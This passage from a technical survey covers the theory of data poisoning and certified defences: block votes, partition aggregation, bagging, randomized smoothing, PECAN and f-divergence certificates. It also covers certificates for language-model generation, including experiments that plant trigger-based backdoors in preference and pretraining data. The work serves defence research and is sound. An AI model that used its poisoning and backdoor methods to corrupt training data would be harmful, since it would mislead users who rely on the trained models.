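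The other method provides certificates and allows the attacker to know everything about the learner. The learner splits the data into √(bN) blocks, here 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An attacker who replaces 100 examples can corrupt at most 100 of the 10,000 votes. If 9,000 models agree on an answer, the attacker would have to corrupt at least 4,000 blocks to change it. An attacker who can also reorder the data could spread changes across many blocks, so the learner then assigns each example to a block by a hash of its content. This learner is *improper*, since a majority vote of linear classifiers, for instance, is usually not a linear classifier.

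The vote protects most inputs. Suppose that models trained on 100 clean examples are wrong 5% of the time on average. The attacker needs half the votes to be wrong and can supply only 1% of them, so at least 49% of the models must be wrong without any poison. That can happen on at most 5/49 of inputs, or about 10%. As the blocks grow, the average error rate falls towards zero, and so does the share of inputs the attacker can change.

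### Budgets that are a fixed fraction of the data

The outcome reverses if the attacker can change a fixed fraction β of the data, however small. For linear classifiers, Gao and colleagues prove that any learner whose error on clean data tends to zero has a targeted risk close to 100% on some distribution, once the dataset is large enough. This holds for both proper and improper learners. The attack only flips labels and doesn't use the learner's random choices, so hiding those choices doesn't help.

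The proof uses two horizontal circles, one directly above the other, with the origin halfway between them. Points on the upper circle are labeled positive and those on the lower circle negative, so a horizontal plane through the origin separates them. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the arc opposite it on the other circle. A tilted plane through the origin now fits the data perfectly. The poisoned data look exactly like a clean sample from a different distribution, which an accurate learner must also be able to learn. Once the learner's error is much smaller than the arc, it gives the flipped label almost everywhere on the arc, including at the target.

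With β = 1%, each arc contains a third of 1% of the data, and a learner with an error of 0.003% would resist the attack on at most about 1% of targets. An improper learner might classify the middle of an arc differently from the rest, so the attacker also shifts the arc by a random amount.

An attacker who does not know the test input is much weaker. Gao and colleagues cite an older result that a learner can keep its overall error on the order of β against such an attacker. If β is 0.1%, that error is low enough for many purposes.

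### The best achievable risk

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable targeted risk is of order dη, where η = b/N and d is the VC dimension. This seems to contradict the circle example. There d is 3, so with η = 0.1% the targeted risk should be of order 0.3%, yet the attack succeeds almost every time.

The two results apply to different learners. Hanneke and colleagues also use blocks and a vote, but they fix the block size at about 1/(7η) examples, or 143 for η = 0.1%, no matter how much data there is. The attacker can reach at most one block in seven, so the vote on an input can be wrong only if at least 5/14 of the models were wrong on it before the attack. The fraction of inputs where this happens is at most 2.8 times the models' average error. A model trained on 1/(7η) examples has an error of order dη, so the targeted risk is also of that order.

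More data gives this learner more blocks, but not larger ones. Its error on clean data may therefore never fall below the order of dη, and the result about learners whose clean error tends to zero does not apply to it. Gao and colleagues note that their proof still allows robust learners with an error of at least the order of b/N. A learner that ignores a false arc must also ignore a true arc of the same size, so it must give up some accuracy to be safe.

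No learner can beat the order of dη, as an example with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way shows. One input is very common, and each of the others has probability η/2. The attacker can relabel every example of any one rare input. The result looks like clean data in which that input has the opposite label, so no learner can label that input correctly in both cases. Together, the rare inputs have probability of about dη/2.

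For a linear classifier with the 5,116 features of the Enron data, dη is already about 0.5 when one example in 10,000 is poisoned, so the guarantee is nearly useless. A proper learner, which outputs one linear classifier instead of a vote, has an even weaker guarantee, of order d³η. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a proper learner can do better.

### When no classifier is perfect

Real labels contain noise, so even the best classifier in the class usually has some error, called OPT. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner, one that makes no random choices, to have an error of at least about 2·OPT on some distribution. The attacker needs a budget only slightly larger than √N examples.

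Suppose, for example, that a learner predicts the next toss of a fair coin by choosing whichever side came up more often in 10,000 past tosses. Without an attacker, it is right 50% of the time, and no other rule can do better. The number of heads in the record is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can usually reverse the majority by changing about 1% of the record. The learner is then wrong more than 95% of the time. Other deterministic rules have the same weakness for coins with a different bias. As the bias moves from tails to heads, the rule must switch its prediction somewhere, and near that point changing a few tosses is enough to change the prediction.

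For deterministic learners, Hanneke and colleagues achieve a targeted risk of C·OPT + O(dη), where C is a constant. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomized learner can avoid the factor C. In the coin problem, it draws 100 past tosses at random and predicts their majority. An attacker who changes 1% of the record changes one of the 100 drawn tosses on average, and one toss can change the prediction only when the vote is nearly tied, which happens roughly one time in ten. For larger classes of classifiers, the learner picks one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training error rises, so a few changed examples barely affect these probabilities. This gives the excess error of about √(dη) mentioned earlier.

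The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance. Suppose the original learner predicts "heads" with probability p after seeing a given dataset. The new learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts "heads" if r is at most p. An attacker who can move p from 0.50 to 0.45 changes the prediction only if r lies between those values, which happens 5% of the time. An attacker who knows r can tell whether the attack will work, but does not succeed more often.

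These results describe how the error scales, but they give almost no protection in practice. The explicit upper bound on the excess error is 36√(dη) · log(e/(dη)), which is below 100% only if dη is less than about 0.000004. For d = 1,000, this requires fewer than about one poisoned example in 250 million. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that the excess error can be as large as √(dη)/36, and that for some fixed distributions an excess of this order keeps recurring however large the dataset grows.

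### Poison with correct labels

In the dog-and-fish attack, the poisoned image had a label that a human would accept. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of training examples, as long as their labels match the true classifier's. This attacker cannot raise the average error much. The clean examples are still in the training set, so a classifier that fits the whole set also fits them, and the usual bound of order d/N holds up to a logarithmic factor.

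The choice of learner can still determine whether a test input is completely safe or not safe at all. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the class consists of all intervals of positive inputs, and in truth every input is negative. One learner outputs the longest positive interval that contains no negative example. With 1,000 examples drawn uniformly at random, the gaps between examples are rarely longer than 0.01, so this learner is at least 99% accurate. But the attacker can add enough correctly labelled negative examples to the other gaps to make the one containing the target the longest. The learner then labels the target positive. This works for any target that is not in the training set, and the average error stays below 1% each time.

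Another learner outputs the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, or no interval if there are none. Correctly labeled examples can only bring its output closer to the true interval, so the attacker gains nothing by adding them.

For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, Blum and colleagues prove that every learner is vulnerable. Their proof in three dimensions places all the clean data on the circle where the true boundary cuts the surface of a ball. All points on this circle are positive. To attack a target on it, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size on the surface, touching the first only at the target, and adds points from it, correctly labelled negative. A different linear classifier, whose boundary cuts the surface at the second circle, also fits all the data but labels the target negative. The two cases are symmetric, so no learner can tell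 which classifier is the true one, and it will be wrong half the time, however much clean data it has from the first circle.

A margin, or gap between the data and the boundary, makes learning possible again but can require an enormous dataset. Blum and colleagues construct distributions with a margin of 1/8 for which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 5,116 dimensions and a tolerated risk of 1%, every learner needs more than 10¹⁷ examples. A support vector machine can need a similarly impractical number even if the attacker adds only one example.

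If the attacker can add at most t examples, about dt/ε clean examples are enough for a targeted risk of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. Solving for ε with N clean examples gives about dt/N, again the VC dimension d times the poisoned fraction t/N. So in the worst case, forcing the attacker to use correct labels doesn't improve the rate.

### Certifying that a prediction is correct

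The certificates from a majority vote guarantee only that poison could not have changed the answer. A learner that ignores its data and labels every email "not spam" has perfect certificates of this kind. Balcan and colleagues' *robustly-reliable learner* instead certifies correctness. It returns a label and a level η, and guarantees that the label is correct if the true classifier belongs to the class and the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the data.

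To classify an input x, the learner finds the classifier with the fewest training errors among those that call x "spam", and does the same for "not spam". Suppose there are 10,000 training emails and these two classifiers make 20 and 150 errors, respectively. The true classifier is wrong only on corrupted emails, so if the attacker corrupted at most 149, it makes at most 149 errors. Every classifier that calls x "not spam" makes at least 150, so the true classifier must call x "spam". The learner therefore returns "spam" with a level of 1.49%. If the two classifiers make the same number of errors, the learner abstains. An ordinary training algorithm that minimises errors can do the search, because adding 10,001 copies of x with a chosen label forces it to give x that label.

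No learner can certify more inputs than this one. If some classifier disagrees with the true one about x and about at most a fraction 2η of the clean examples, the attacker can relabel half of the examples on which they disagree. The resulting data differ from a clean dataset for either classifier in at most a fraction η of the examples, so no learner can certify an answer for x.

The share of inputs that get a certificate depends on the data distribution. For linear classifiers through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues show that the uncertified share is at most π√d(2η + ε), where d is the dimension, η is the poisoned fraction of the data and ε is a sampling error. With 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.1%, the learner certifies at least 80% of inputs in nine dimensions. In 100 dimensions the bound guarantees only 34%, and above about 230 dimensions it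 guarantees nothing.

The certificate also assumes that the true classifier belongs to the class, which the user cannot verify. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to classes without a perfect classifier, but the guarantee is weaker. The learner can then certify a wrong prediction for an input if every low-error classifier in the class also misclassifies it.

### Why flexible models abstain

A robustly-reliable learner abstains on a test input x whenever two classifiers from its class fit the training data perfectly but disagree about x. Large neural networks can usually fit either label for one more input, so a learner for that class abstains on nearly everything outside the training set, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

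*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) avoids this problem by ranking classifiers by complexity. Given a limit b on the number of poisoned examples, its learner finds the simplest classifier with at most b training errors and returns that classifier's label for the test input x. It also returns the complexity of the simplest classifier that has at most b training errors but labels x differently. The returned label is correct if the attacker added at most b examples and the true classifier's complexity is below the returned value.

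In the main example, inputs lie on a line, and a classifier's complexity is the number of times its label changes from left to right. No classifier with fewer than seven changes fits all the training data. The table shows the guarantees for one test point.

| Poisoned examples allowed | Prediction | Correct if the true number of changes is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 9 |
| 1 | + | 7 |
| 2 | + | 5 |
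| 4 | + | 3 |
| 6 | none | – |
| 7 | − | 1 |

A user who believes that there are at most two poisoned examples and that the true label changes at most four times can rely on the answer "+". With seven poisoned examples, only a user who already believes that all inputs have the same label still has a guarantee.

If the true classifier has c changes, and clean data are reasonably common on both sides of each change, about (b + 1)c/ε examples are enough to certify all but a fraction ε of inputs, up to logarithmic factors. For ten changes, ten poisoned examples and ε = 1%, that is about 11,000 examples, ignoring the logarithmic factors. An attacker trying to reduce the number of certified inputs does best by adding nothing. The learner already allows for every classifier with up to b errors, and extra examples can only rule some of them out.

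Complexity can also depend on the test point x. One of Blum and Saless's measures is high when x lies close to the classifier's boundary. This measure works even if the class contains every possible function. In that case, the simplest classifier that labels x positive can have a boundary as far from x as the (b + 1)th nearest negative example, so the learner only has to compare distances.

But for a neural network, a user would need a measure of complexity by which the true function is simple, and a way to search for the simplest competing function for each new input. Blum and Saless acknowledge that this can take a great deal of computation. For a measure based on the margin around all the data, they prove that implementing an optimal learner is NP-hard with three or more classes.

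### Learners that decide group by group

Other results limit how many poisoned examples a defence can tolerate. Jagielski and colleagues prove such a limit for data that fall into k separate groups, when the learner's decision about a group depends only on the examples in that group. For any dataset of N examples, some attack that adds at most N/k examples makes the learner return its original model with probability below one half.

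The smallest group has at most N/k examples. If the attacker adds a copy of each of them with the opposite label, both labels have equal support and the learner has no basis for choosing the right one. This generalises the earlier example of majority votes within 1,000 groups. If the smallest group makes up 0.01% of the distribution and the dataset has 100,000 examples, adding 20 examples is enough with probability at least 99.3%.

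The theorem applies to real models only to the extent that they classify inputs group by group. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier theory that nearest-neighbour methods and linear models with more parameters than examples do this, along with some evidence that neural networks do too. Their own attacks were consistent with this. When they added as many mislabelled images as a CIFAR-10 cluster contained, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 33 percentage points in a small network and 62 in a larger pretrained one. They suggest that larger models may learn more group-specific boundaries. But the clusters varied widely in how vulnerable they were, and none fell to zero accuracy even with twice as many mislabelled images as members, so real networks must share some information between groups. The theorem also doesn't account for human help, such as a carefully labelled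 validation set that covers the vulnerable groups, which could reveal an attack.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a separate limit for each input. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, when classifying that input.

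With N = 50,000, an input that needs 100 examples could tolerate about 500 poisoned ones, and an input that needs 10,000 could tolerate about five. At these limits, a random sample of n examples, just large enough to learn from, contains about one poisoned example.

Wang and colleagues prove this scaling in simple cases. In one, each of m possible inputs has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. Each input appears about N/m times in a training set of N examples, so an attacker who changes about that many examples can erase or reverse the evidence for its label. In another case, the inputs fall into k obvious clusters and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label, so the number of examples it needs and the number an attacker must change depend on k instead of m. They also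 derive the same scaling for classes that follow bell curves with equal spread in every direction.

The conjecture is consistent with several results above. In the theorem on groups, a learner needs about k examples to see one member of a typical group, and N/k poisoned examples are enough for an attack. Learning a class with VC dimension d to error ε takes roughly d/ε examples. Setting the budget ηN equal to N/(d/ε) gives ε = dη, which is the best achievable targeted risk.

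A more general argument starts from two possible distributions, U and V, that require different answers for the same input. Their total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell U from V, and that an attacker can make a dataset of N examples from U look like data from V by changing about δN of them. If δ is 0.1%, the learner needs at least on the order of 1,000 clean examples, and the attacker can do this by changing about 0.1% of the dataset.

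But 1/δ is only a minimum, and noisy labels can require many more examples. Suppose an input's label is 1 with probability 50.5% and 0 otherwise. A learner needs about 16,000 examples of this input to identify the more common label with 90% confidence. With N = 100,000, the learner would tolerate about six poisoned examples under the conjecture. But in a majority vote over all 100,000 labels, the more common label leads by about 1,000, so an attacker would have to flip about 500 labels. The ratio between the actual and conjectured tolerances grows without limit as the probability approaches 50%, so multiplying the conjectured tolerance by a constant cannot correct it. The conjecture can therefore hold only where labels are fairly reliable, as they are in the memorisation and cluster examples.

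The conjecture also does not directly cover attackers who must choose one dataset for all test inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that adding up the damage to separate inputs may overestimate the damage such an attacker can do, because the poison needed for one input may not work for another.

The experimental evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues made the models in a certified majority vote more data-efficient by changing only how they augmented the training images. The vote could then provably tolerate twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and three times as many on a set of German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that needing less data makes a learner harder to poison, but it does not test whether N/n is an upper limit. For real images, nobody knows how few examples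 the best possible learner would need.

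## Which defences certify individual predictions, and at what cost?

Majority votes over separately trained models also work with neural networks. The winning prediction's lead yields a *pointwise certificate*, a proof that the prediction on a given input stays the same under every corruption within a stated budget. Other defences obtain these certificates by adding random noise to the training data. All these defences need many models or lose accuracy, and most do both.

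### One changed example, one changed vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) apply the block vote from the previous section to neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A hash of each training example's content assigns it to one of k parts, one model trains on each part, and the final prediction is the models' most common answer. They also sort each part and fix the random seed before training, so a model whose part has not changed comes out exactly the same. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

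Suppose that 250 models vote on an image, with 160 votes for "cat", 70 for "dog" and 20 for "fox". The most damaging change turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the lead of 90 by two. After 45 such changes, the two classes are tied at 115. The certificate therefore covers 45 insertions or deletions if ties go to "cat", but only 44 if they go to "dog". "Fox" doesn't limit the certificate, because it would need 70 changes to tie with "cat".

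Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion. The new version may hash to a different part, so one replacement can change two votes. The certificate therefore covers 22 replacements, regardless of how ties are broken.

The user can compute the certificate from data that an attacker has already poisoned, because the number of insertions and deletions separating two datasets is the same in either direction. If at most 45 separate the poisoned dataset from the clean one, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction.

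### What the vote costs

More models allow larger certificates, because k models can never certify a prediction against more than k/2 changes. But each model then has less training data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The median budget is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified. Training times are totals for one GPU, but the models can train in parallel.

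| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without attack | Median budget | Share of training set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% | 2.7 hours |

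Digits can be learned from very little data. Each of the 3,000 MNIST models trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, but the models make different mistakes, so their vote is right 93.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained on all the data exceeds 90% accuracy, but splitting the data among even 50 models lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. The models can then learn features from all the images, without their labels, and each model uses the labels in its own part of the data only to train its final classifier. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and had a median certificate of 392 flipped labels.

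In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested partition votes on a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models certifies a prediction against at most eight changes to the training data. On the easier task of including the right class among 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%.

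Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by √k, since a model trained on less data can be smaller. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but the time to classify the 50,000 validation images rose from 14 seconds to 78.

A vote can also stop attacks that use far more poisoned examples than its certificate covers, because the certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. Wang and Feizi put a one-pixel trigger on 1,281 training images. The backdoor succeeded 67.4% of the time against a single model, 15.5% against three and 0.4% against 16. Splitting the data leaves the poisoned fraction in each part about the same but reduces the number of poisoned images each model trains on, and a backdoor often needs a minimum number of them to work. With a 16×16-pixel trigger, about 80 poisoned images per model were enough, and the backdoor succeeded 99% of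 the time against 16 models.

### Random samples and overlapping parts

In bagging, an older way of combining models, each model trains on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also yields certificates. Suppose the dataset has n examples, the attacker replaces r of them, and each model trains on k random draws. A sample misses all the poison with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ, so the poison can reach at most a share

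t = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ

of all the models that random sampling could produce. In the worst case, all of these switch from the most common answer to the runner-up. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of those two answers without the poison, the prediction is safe as long as p₁ − p₂ > 2t.

For MNIST, with 60,000 training images, samples of 100 and a gap of 0.5, this allows 172 replacements. Samples of 30 would allow 572 with the same gap, but smaller samples make the models less accurate and usually narrow the gap. Jia and colleagues prove that certifying more replacements would require assumptions about how the models learn.

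Training every possible model is infeasible, so the method trains 1,000 and calculates a cautious estimate of the gap. Its certificates for all 10,000 test images hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence, whereas partition certificates hold with certainty.

Bagging correctly classified and certified 91.1% of MNIST images against 100 poisoned examples, counting each replacement as one change. A partition vote counts a replacement as a deletion and an insertion, so it has to allow for 200 changes to cover the same attack, and with 1,200 models it then certifies 86.5% of images. If the attacker only inserts ten poisoned images into CIFAR-10, partitioning certifies 46% of images, compared with less than 40% for bagging. On a smaller task with only the digits 1 and 7, Jia and colleagues certified 97.0% of images against 50 poisoned examples, while an earlier method based on differential privacy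 certified none.

*Finite aggregation* improves on partition votes by letting the models' training sets overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits CIFAR-10 into 1,600 parts and gives each part to 32 of 1,600 models. As in a vote over 50 disjoint parts, each model trains on a fiftieth of the data and each example reaches a fiftieth of the models.

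The certificate is larger because it takes into account how those 32 models already vote. Changing a vote already cast for the runner-up does not help the attacker. If 16 of the 32 models vote for the winner, 12 for the runner-up and four for other classes, one poisoned example can narrow the lead by at most 2 × 16 + 4 = 36 votes instead of 64. With ten changes allowed, the share of images both classified correctly and certified rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy, but this required training 32 times as many models. Wang and colleagues show that, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible budget when they use the most data-efficient learner, so much larger gains may be impossible.

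All these certificates allow the attacker to choose different poison for each test image. In the paper on finite aggregation, Wang and colleagues also measure what happens if the attacker must choose one poisoned dataset for the whole test set, as in an average-loss guarantee. With 50 partition models on CIFAR-10 and a single inserted or deleted example, at least 68.8% of test images stay correct under any one dataset, while 67.9% have individual certificates. The difference comes from images whose predictions an attacker might change separately but not all with the same dataset. The calculation is computationally intensive, and they report it only for one change, so the gap for more changes is unknown.

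### How a probability gap becomes a radius

Bagging is a form of *randomised smoothing*, which averages a prediction over random changes to the data, such as resampling or added noise. If the noise is large enough, a dataset with a few malicious changes looks much like a clean dataset with different noise, so the average prediction hardly changes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied this to flipped labels in 2020. Levine and Feizi describe the method as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability, training a classifier, and taking the most common answer over all the random versions. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the result directly instead of training thousands of models, so the certificates involve no sampling error. The median CIFAR-10 image had a certificate for 175 flipped labels. On MNIST, accuracy without an attack was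 below 60%, and most images had no certificate for 200 flips.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add noise to the training images to protect against backdoors. They train many models, each on a differently noised copy of the dataset, and combine the answers. The certificate limits the total size of the trigger patterns in the training data,

R = √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₘ‖²),

where δᵢ is the change to the pixels of the ith poisoned image.

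The size of the certificate depends on the gap between the two most common answers. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The attacker's changes shift the centre of this noise by a distance R. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the worst effect of such a shift. The probability of the top answer can fall from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − R/σ) at most, and that of the runner-up can rise from p₂ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The top answer is still ahead if

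R < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this radius is 1.28. An attacker who changes each image by a length of 0.1 could poison 164 images without exceeding it. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so the certificate would cover only one such image. More noise increases σ but makes the images harder to learn from, which narrows the gap between p₁ and p₂.

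Certificates of this kind are small in practice. Levine and Feizi note that the largest one Weber and colleagues reported for telling two digits apart was 2 pixels across all 13,007 training images. They add that the certificate covers only attacks that do not change labels. In Weber and colleagues' formal definition, the comparison model trains on data without the trigger patterns but with any labels the attacker changed.

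### An unchanged prediction under a trigger can still be wrong

Suppose a partition vote classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, and the prediction is certified against 45 changes to the training data. If the attacker made no more than 45 changes, poisoning did not cause the mistake, because an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same prediction. A certificate that covers only the training data applies to the input as given, with or without a trigger, and does not rule out that the trigger also makes clean models misclassify the sign.

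Some triggers fool clean models. In the *BackFed* benchmark, an optimised trigger worked up to 60% of the time before any malicious client joined training. To rule this out, a defender also needs a certificate that covers changes to the test input. The table shows which predictions each kind of certificate proves equal.

| The certificate covers changes to | One prediction | The equal prediction |
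|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Poisoned model, triggered input | Clean model, triggered input |
| Test input only | Any one model, triggered input | The same model, original input |
| Both | Poisoned model, triggered input | Clean model, original input |

Papers appear to disagree about whether partition votes defend against backdoors. Wang and Feizi count them as a defence, assuming that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) write that such votes cannot defend against backdoors and report breaking them with two known attacks. Both claims are compatible with the theorem, because it guarantees that poisoning within the budget will not change the prediction on a triggered input, but not that adding the trigger will leave the prediction unchanged.

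Even a certificate that covers both changes does not prove that the prediction is correct, because the clean model may have misclassified the original input. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of labelled test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified.

### Covering the poison and the trigger together

PECAN trains one network on each part of the data and adds a test of whether any permitted change to the input could alter that network's vote. For image and malware classifiers, one such test calculates a range that contains every output the network could produce under those changes. If the range is too wide to rule out a different vote, the network abstains.

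Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of networks with a proven vote for the winner and for the runner-up, and let N₃ be the number that abstain. In the worst case, the trigger turns every abstaining network into a vote for the runner-up. The certificate then covers

(N₁ − N₂ − N₃)/2

insertions or deletions, rounded down, with one vote subtracted from the lead if ties go to the runner-up. Suppose that in the vote of 160 to 70 to 20, the check fails for 30 networks that vote for the winner, ten that vote for the runner-up and five others. The certificate shrinks from 45 changes to (130 − 60 − 45)/2, or 12 after rounding. If many more networks abstained, there would be no certificate at all, even for clean training data.

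Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip, a method that combines bagging with random noise, on digits, photographs and malware. In this comparison, the trigger could change only one feature of an input, such as a single pixel. PECAN had higher certified accuracy on all three datasets and computed its certificates in seconds, while BagFlip took hours. PECAN's certificates still covered only a small share of the training data. With 400 networks trained on 600,000 software files, no certificate can cover more than 100 replaced files, or 0.017%.

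PECAN also reduced the average success rate of an image backdoor from 90.2% to 0.7% and that of a malware backdoor from 66.4% to 2.2%. With PECAN, an attack counts as successful only if the defence gives a wrong answer with a large enough certificate. A defence that abstained on every input would have an attack success rate of zero, so interpreting these results also requires knowing how often PECAN abstains.

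Bagging, a voting method, assumes that a single poisoned example in a sample gives the attacker full control of the model trained on that sample, however slight the change to the example. RAB, a noise method, accounts for the size of the changes but trains every model on all the poisoned images. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the two approaches by setting separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the size of the trigger on the test input.

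Rose and Oprea's method draws a random sample of the training data and then adds noise to the features, the labels and the test input. They bound the *f-divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between what the noise produces from clean data and from poisoned data. They then check whether any change of that size could change the prediction to the runner-up class. They can bound each source of noise separately and combine the results, so a new type of attack does not require a new proof.

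The total variation distance is the simplest divergence for showing the benefit. Suppose each sample contains s poisoned examples, with changes of length at most ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The distance between the noised versions of that sample is then at most 2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1. Averaging over s gives

t = Σ P(s) · (2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1),

and, as with bagging, the prediction is safe if the probability gap exceeds 2t. If the attacker poisons 1% of the data and each sample has 100 examples, bagging alone gives t = 0.63. The gap would have to exceed 1.27, which is impossible. With noise and ε = σ/2, t is 0.15 and a gap of 0.31 is enough. Adding a trigger of the same length to the test input replaces s by s + 1 in the formula and raises the required gap to 0.54.

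On the digits 1 and 7, RAB's certified accuracy dropped to a trivial level once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the images. Rose and Oprea still certified over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images were poisoned, with changes and triggers of length at most 1. This advantage depends on a tight limit on each change. On full MNIST, with no trigger on the test input, raising the limit from 1 to 2 left almost no improvement over plain bagging. Random label noise improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. Their framework covers replacements but not insertions or deletions, and it needed 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

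### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so changing one token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition votes to this setting. All the models vote on the next token, the winner is added to the text, and they vote again. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

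A *stability* guarantee means that poison cannot change the model's text at all, while a *validity* guarantee means only that poison cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. Stability is often stricter than necessary. Changing the first word of a reply about cleaning a kitchen from "You" to "To" does no harm, but changing the reply to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

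Validity can be certified for larger poisoning budgets because the attacker has to make one specific answer win. In the vote of 160 to 70 to 20, the attacker can change the winning answer by switching about 45 votes from the winner to the runner-up. Making the answer with 20 votes win takes about 70 switches, and an answer with no votes needs about 80. If the runner-up is close behind the winner, the attacker may have to take votes from both. However, a validity certificate covers only the harmful text it names, so a differently worded version needs a separate certificate.

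Ghitu and Wicker applied this to a one-billion-parameter model that calls software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts, one per model, and certified that poison could not turn the ensemble's call into another valid call. The median certificate covered up to 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum for 500 models. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One response took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3, though running all the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

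They also certified models fine-tuned on human preferences between helpful and harmless replies, this time with 20 parts and budgets of one to nine poisoned examples. For the smallest model, the certified length with one poisoned example averaged 6.1 tokens for stability and 20.8 for validity. With nine, the averages fell to 0.5 and 9.2.

Some of the higher figures come from *collective certificates*, which limit how many prompts in a batch of 100 an attacker can change with one poisoned dataset. With nine poisoned examples, 54.8% of prompts had an individual certificate that the first token could not become the harmful one, while the collective certificate covered 99%. Like an average-loss guarantee, the collective certificate does not identify which prompts are safe, so it offers less to someone worried about one particular prompt.

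In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with a certain question. The most successful attacks worked 40% to 48% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the ensemble. Other combinations of model and subject were less vulnerable even without the ensemble, with success rates as low as 1.3%.

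The certificates cover at most nine poisoned examples, so they do not explain this drop. Poisoning 10% of the data far exceeds that limit and puts poison in every part. Each model in the ensemble saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. It also trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, so it may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor.

The guarantee covers only fine-tuning. All models in the ensemble start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could affect every vote. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining with 250 documents. Partitioning the pretraining text would prevent this, but the developer would have to pretrain many models, each on a small share of the text.

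### Certified counts and the fractions that filters tolerate

Sever's proof covers corruption of up to about 3% of the data, and the bound for RandEigen, the filter that runs at every training step, holds for up to one twelfth. On CIFAR-10, these fractions are 1,500 and about 4,200 images, while the median certificate from a partition vote covers nine images.

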